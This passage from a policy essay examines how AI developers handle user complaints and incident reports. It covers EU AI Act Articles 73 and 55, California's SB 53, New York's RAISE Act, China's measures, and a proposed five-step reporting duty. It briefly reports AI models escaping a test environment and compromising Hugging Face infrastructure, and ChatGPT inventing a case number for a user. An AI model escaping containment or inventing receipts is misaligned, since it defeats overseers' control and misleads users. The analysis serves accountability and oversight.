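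The copyright case may test how well this works. *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (Whitford, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to clarify the status of a newly alleged store of chat logs. In July the publishers asked for sanctions. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misdescribed collections of logs that it had already de-identified and could search, and that this forced the court and the publishers to settle for the sample of 20 million.

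The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the publishers say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters' request for comment. If large news organizations with experienced lawyers needed years to discover which logs existed, a patient with a screenshot would have little chance of finding out.

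A missing log is stronger evidence against the developer when logs rarely disappear by accident. Suppose that a decision-maker initially considers a log equally likely to help the user or the developer, and that the developer hides one in ten of the logs that would hurt it. If only 1% of logs disappear by accident, a missing log is about 92% likely to have been unfavorable to the developer. If routine deletion has already removed 60% of all logs, the probability is only about 52%, so the missing log is almost no evidence against the developer.

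An adverse inference could also encourage developers to hoard chats, which a fixed retention period is meant to prevent. The inference should therefore apply only to logs from that period and to logs that the developer should have kept because of a report. If the user deleted the chat before reporting it, the developer should not be blamed for the missing log.

The inference should also cover only what the log could have shown. If the developer lost the record of the woman's chat a week after she complained, it is fair to assume that the chatbot told her to stop taking her tablets, but not that the advice made her ill, because no log could have shown that.

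## What developers must disclose about reports, and to whom

A developer that has read the woman's log knows more about her complaint than anyone else, but this helps other people only if the developer shares what it found. It could answer her, notify a public authority, warn other users and developers, or publish its findings.

These four kinds of disclosure require different amounts of proof. The developer can answer her without any, because "we read the log and the advice isn't there" is a complete reply. An authority can use a mere suspicion, as drug regulators do. A warning to other patients needs firmer evidence, since a false alarm could make them distrust correct advice about their tablets. Publishing a finding that the model is defective needs the most, although a company can publish how many complaints it received without deciding whether any were right. Most AI-specific laws cover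 only notifying an authority.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers, roughly its term for developers, to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition requires actual harm, so it excludes the version of the medicine case in which the woman calls her pharmacist and keeps taking her tablets.

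Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is ten days. For disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law, the limit is two days. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause until it has told the authority. This should help preserve the version an investigator would need for a fair rerun.

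A single complaint can start the 15-day reporting period, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a pattern. The period can also start when a deployer, or professional user of the system, learns of the incident. A hospital's knowledge would count, but a patient's would not until she told the provider or the hospital. The provider judges for itself whether the system is reasonably likely to have caused the incident. If it never opens the log, it can say it hasn't established this. US household-product law treats a company as knowing what a careful check would have revealed, but Article 73 has no express rule like this.

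Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but its practical starting date is now unclear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU (2026) attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place.

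The amendments don't postpone Article 73 itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still lists August 2 as the general starting date, except for provisions with their own dates. So Article 73 formally applies, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those systems don't apply yet. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under it until December 2027. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will generally be exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

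Even then, Article 73 would probably never lead to a report of the woman's illness. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't normally become high-risk because a patient asks it about her tablets. An app sold to guide treatment could be a medical device and therefore high-risk, but Article 73 limits reporting for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Separate rules for devices would cover reports of physical harm.

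### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act fits products such as ChatGPT better. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The duty began in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

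The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories agree to look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties clear channels for reporting them. A signatory must notify the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. As with drug reports, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

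This rule comes closer to covering the woman than the other European and American rules do. It gives her a channel, and her illness could count as serious harm to health. But the developer decides whether the harm was serious enough and whether its model contributed. If a support agent files her complaint under product feedback, the AI Office may never hear of it.

Regulators seem to have had trouble learning even about prominent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI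 and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, which suggests that the companies' notifications had not fully informed it. Hugging Face had engineers who could investigate a break-in, but a patient may not realize that a chatbot contributed to her illness.

She could also complain to the authorities herself. Article 85 of the AI Act allows complaints from anyone who has grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. Since July 2026, the AI Office has supervised most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and it can act on such a complaint before opening a formal investigation. It can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to keep data, which could keep her log from being routinely deleted. If a formal investigation leads to a decision, the Office must publish it and name the company.

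But she would have to allege a breach of the Act, and one piece of bad medical advice doesn't clearly break any part of it. The Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the log would not automatically reach her lawyers. The Office has four months to answer a national authority that refers a case to it, but the European Union's amendments set no deadline for answering her.

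For some sexual imagery, the AI Act makes a company's response to user reports part of the test of whether its product is legal. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image tool falls under the ban if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks adequate safeguards, including ones that correct "observed or reported misuse". A company that ignored reports of such images would weaken its defense. No similar provision covers medical advice.

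### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that these developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but only 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt.

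SB 53 also directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel for the public to report such incidents. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From 2027, it will publish a yearly summary without names.

The woman could use this channel, but her illness would not qualify as a critical safety incident. That term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, and injury or death after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like the threshold in OpenAI's framework, this excludes harm to patients one at a time in separate incidents.

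New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, though it gives developers 72 hours to report. Both laws require a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could promise in its plan to investigate every complaint of serious harm, but neither law requires it to make that promise.

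### Rules that require an answer

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also require providers to offer a convenient complaint channel, publish their procedures and response times, and tell people the outcome of their complaints. Anyone who complains is therefore entitled to a reply, whether or not the provider believes them. However, a provider could comply with a perfunctory reply. Because the same measures restrict political content, people can also use the channel to get lawful criticism removed.

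| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Can one complaint trigger it? | Who decides? | Does it cover the woman's illness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Yes | The provider | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Applies, with extra time for older models | Yes, if the harm is serious | The developer | Possibly |
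| SB 53 | In force | Only for a critical safety incident | The developer, though the state can review public reports | No |
| RAISE Act | Due to start on January 1, 2027 | Only for a critical safety incident | The developer | No |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Yes | The user, by complaining | Yes, but only with a reply |

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to warn other patients. Article 20 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to inform deployers when they correct a system that doesn't comply with the Act. That requirement has been postponed, however, and people who use a chatbot privately are not deployers.

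Longpre and colleagues found that organizations that receive flaw reports don't share them with other developers by default, even though some flaws affect many companies' models. Whoever discovers such a flaw has to report it to each company separately.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers sometimes publish detailed accounts of their failures, as Anthropic did after its two investigations and OpenAI did after the sycophancy episode. These accounts explain causes that no outsider could have found. But the company chooses which failures to describe, and all three accounts followed widespread public complaints. A patient who complains privately puts much less pressure on a developer to publish.

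Two public collections depend less on the companies' choices. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both rely heavily on news stories and take reports about any developer's system. In Longpre and colleagues' survey, the AI Incident Database accepted anonymous reports but did not coordinate with other organizations, while the OECD's monitor coordinated with other organizations but did not accept anonymous reports. The OECD's form covered 21 kinds of information, and the database's form covered nine.

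Neither organization can read a developer's log, so an entry shows only that somebody made an allegation. Entries based on news stories also overrepresent dramatic events. A lawsuit over a death will probably appear, while 50 overnight hospital stays may not.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know what share of behavior reports leads to a public finding. Publishing five postmortems would be impressive if a company had confirmed six serious problems, but poor if it had confirmed 500. The curl project has disclosed what share of its security reports turned out to be real, so such figures can be made public.

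From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure doesn't measure how often users complained about the chatbot or how often their complaints were justified.

### A duty in five steps

A law could fill most of these gaps without requiring a developer to accept every complaint as true. It could set out five steps, each requiring very little from the reporter. The time limits here are illustrative.

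| Step | What the reporter supplies | What the developer does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | A description and a way to reply | Sends a case number | Two working days |
| Preserve | Enough detail to find the conversation | Saves the log, memories and model version | As soon as it finds them |
| Investigate | An account of serious harm or danger | Reads the log and looks for similar cases | 30 days |
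| Give reasons | Nothing more | Explains what it found and what it could not determine | At the end of the investigation |
| Publish totals | Nothing more | Counts reports, confirmed behaviors, defects and fixes | Every three months |

The reporting system, not the model, should issue the case number, so that a user like Allan Brooks could tell a real receipt from one that ChatGPT had invented. Users could also take that number to a regulator, who could then ask for the file. The developer would no longer be the only one deciding whether the authorities hear about a complaint.

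The reasons should address the four claims separately. A developer might tell the woman that the log contains the advice, that the model repeated it in 12 of 400 reruns, and that engineers consider it a defect because nothing she wrote justified stopping the tablets. It could add that it can't tell whether the advice made her ill. She would then know which claim she still has to prove if she wants compensation. Someone in Jane Doe's position, who reports another person's account, would be told only that a reviewer had read the relevant chats and whether the company had acted.

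The developer would decide whether to notify an authority or warn others based on its investigation. The threshold in Article 73, a reasonable likelihood that the system contributed to serious harm, would be suitable for notifying an authority. The developer should warn users only after it has confirmed the behavior and knows that it can recur, unless the possible injury is so severe that even a few days' delay would be dangerous.

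Published totals would make it easier to check a developer's decisions. Suppose one company confirms the reported behavior in 60% of the complaints for which it has a log, and a rival confirms it in 5%. The rival's users may be less reliable, or its reviewers may reject too many valid complaints. To find out, a regulator could have independent reviewers reread a random sample of 300 complaints the rival rejected. If they found no mistakes, the regulator could be 95% confident that less than about 1% (3/300) of the rejections were wrong. At $200 a log, the check would cost $60,000.

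### Objections to the duty

Developers may worry that rivals or activists would use the duty to harass them. If a campaign sent 10,000 copies of one complaint, investigating each separately would cost $2 million. Developers should therefore be allowed to group reports of the same conversation, investigate once and send everyone the same answer. They should also publish confirmed cases separately from raw complaints, so that a campaign couldn't make a product look dangerous just by filing more complaints. Neither measure stops someone who stages hundreds of different conversations, but the developer could often detect the staging from the logs.

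Disclosure can also help people misuse a model. A report that explains exactly how to get weapon instructions from a chatbot would be dangerous to publish before the developer has fixed the problem. Cybersecurity law already addresses this risk by requiring companies to tell authorities first. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that in exceptional circumstances the authority that receives a notification can delay sharing it with authorities elsewhere in the EU.

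For AI, Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend putting sensitive details about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. The argument for secrecy is much weaker in the medicine case, because telling patients that a chatbot has wrongly advised people to stop taking their tablets gives an attacker almost nothing to use.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what developers publish. If a company reported one complaint about a rare disease in a small country, neighbors might recognize the patient. The company could combine categories with fewer than ten reports, as health statisticians often do. But that threshold could hide a new and deadly problem, so developers should still send small counts to the regulator in confidence. Authorities could normally work from redacted logs and ask for the full text only when the details mattered.

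The cost would fall hardest on small developers. A company of five people that received 40 complaints a month would spend $96,000 a year reading a log for each. If only one in ten described serious harm or danger, investigating only those would cost $9,600. Many small companies also build on another developer's model and can't tell why the model gave a particular answer. They could preserve their own records and forward the report, which would be easier with a shared format like FLARE-AI's. The European Union already lets smaller companies use simplified documentation for high-risk systems, and a complaint law could do the same. A complete exemption would be harder to justify, because a small company's health app can hurt a patient just as badly.

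The most difficult objection is that companies may stop looking for problems they would have to report. Suppose one log review in 50 reveals a reportable problem, and each notification costs the developer $500,000 in legal work and bad publicity. The duty then adds an average of $10,000 to the cost of a $200 review. Suppose also that regulators would discover one in ten of the problems a company didn't look for. A company that considered only these costs would keep reviewing logs only if the fine for each discovered problem exceeded about $5.1 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

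These numbers leave out a company's other reasons to look, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Even so, they suggest that a duty based only on what a developer knows would reward ignorance. A better rule would treat a developer as knowing whatever a reasonable reading of the log would have shown, whether or not anyone there read it, as section 15(b) does for household products. Stating that notification is not an admission of fault would also make it less risky for developers. Publishing totals for every large developer at once would keep the first company that looks carefully from appearing to have the most dangerous product.
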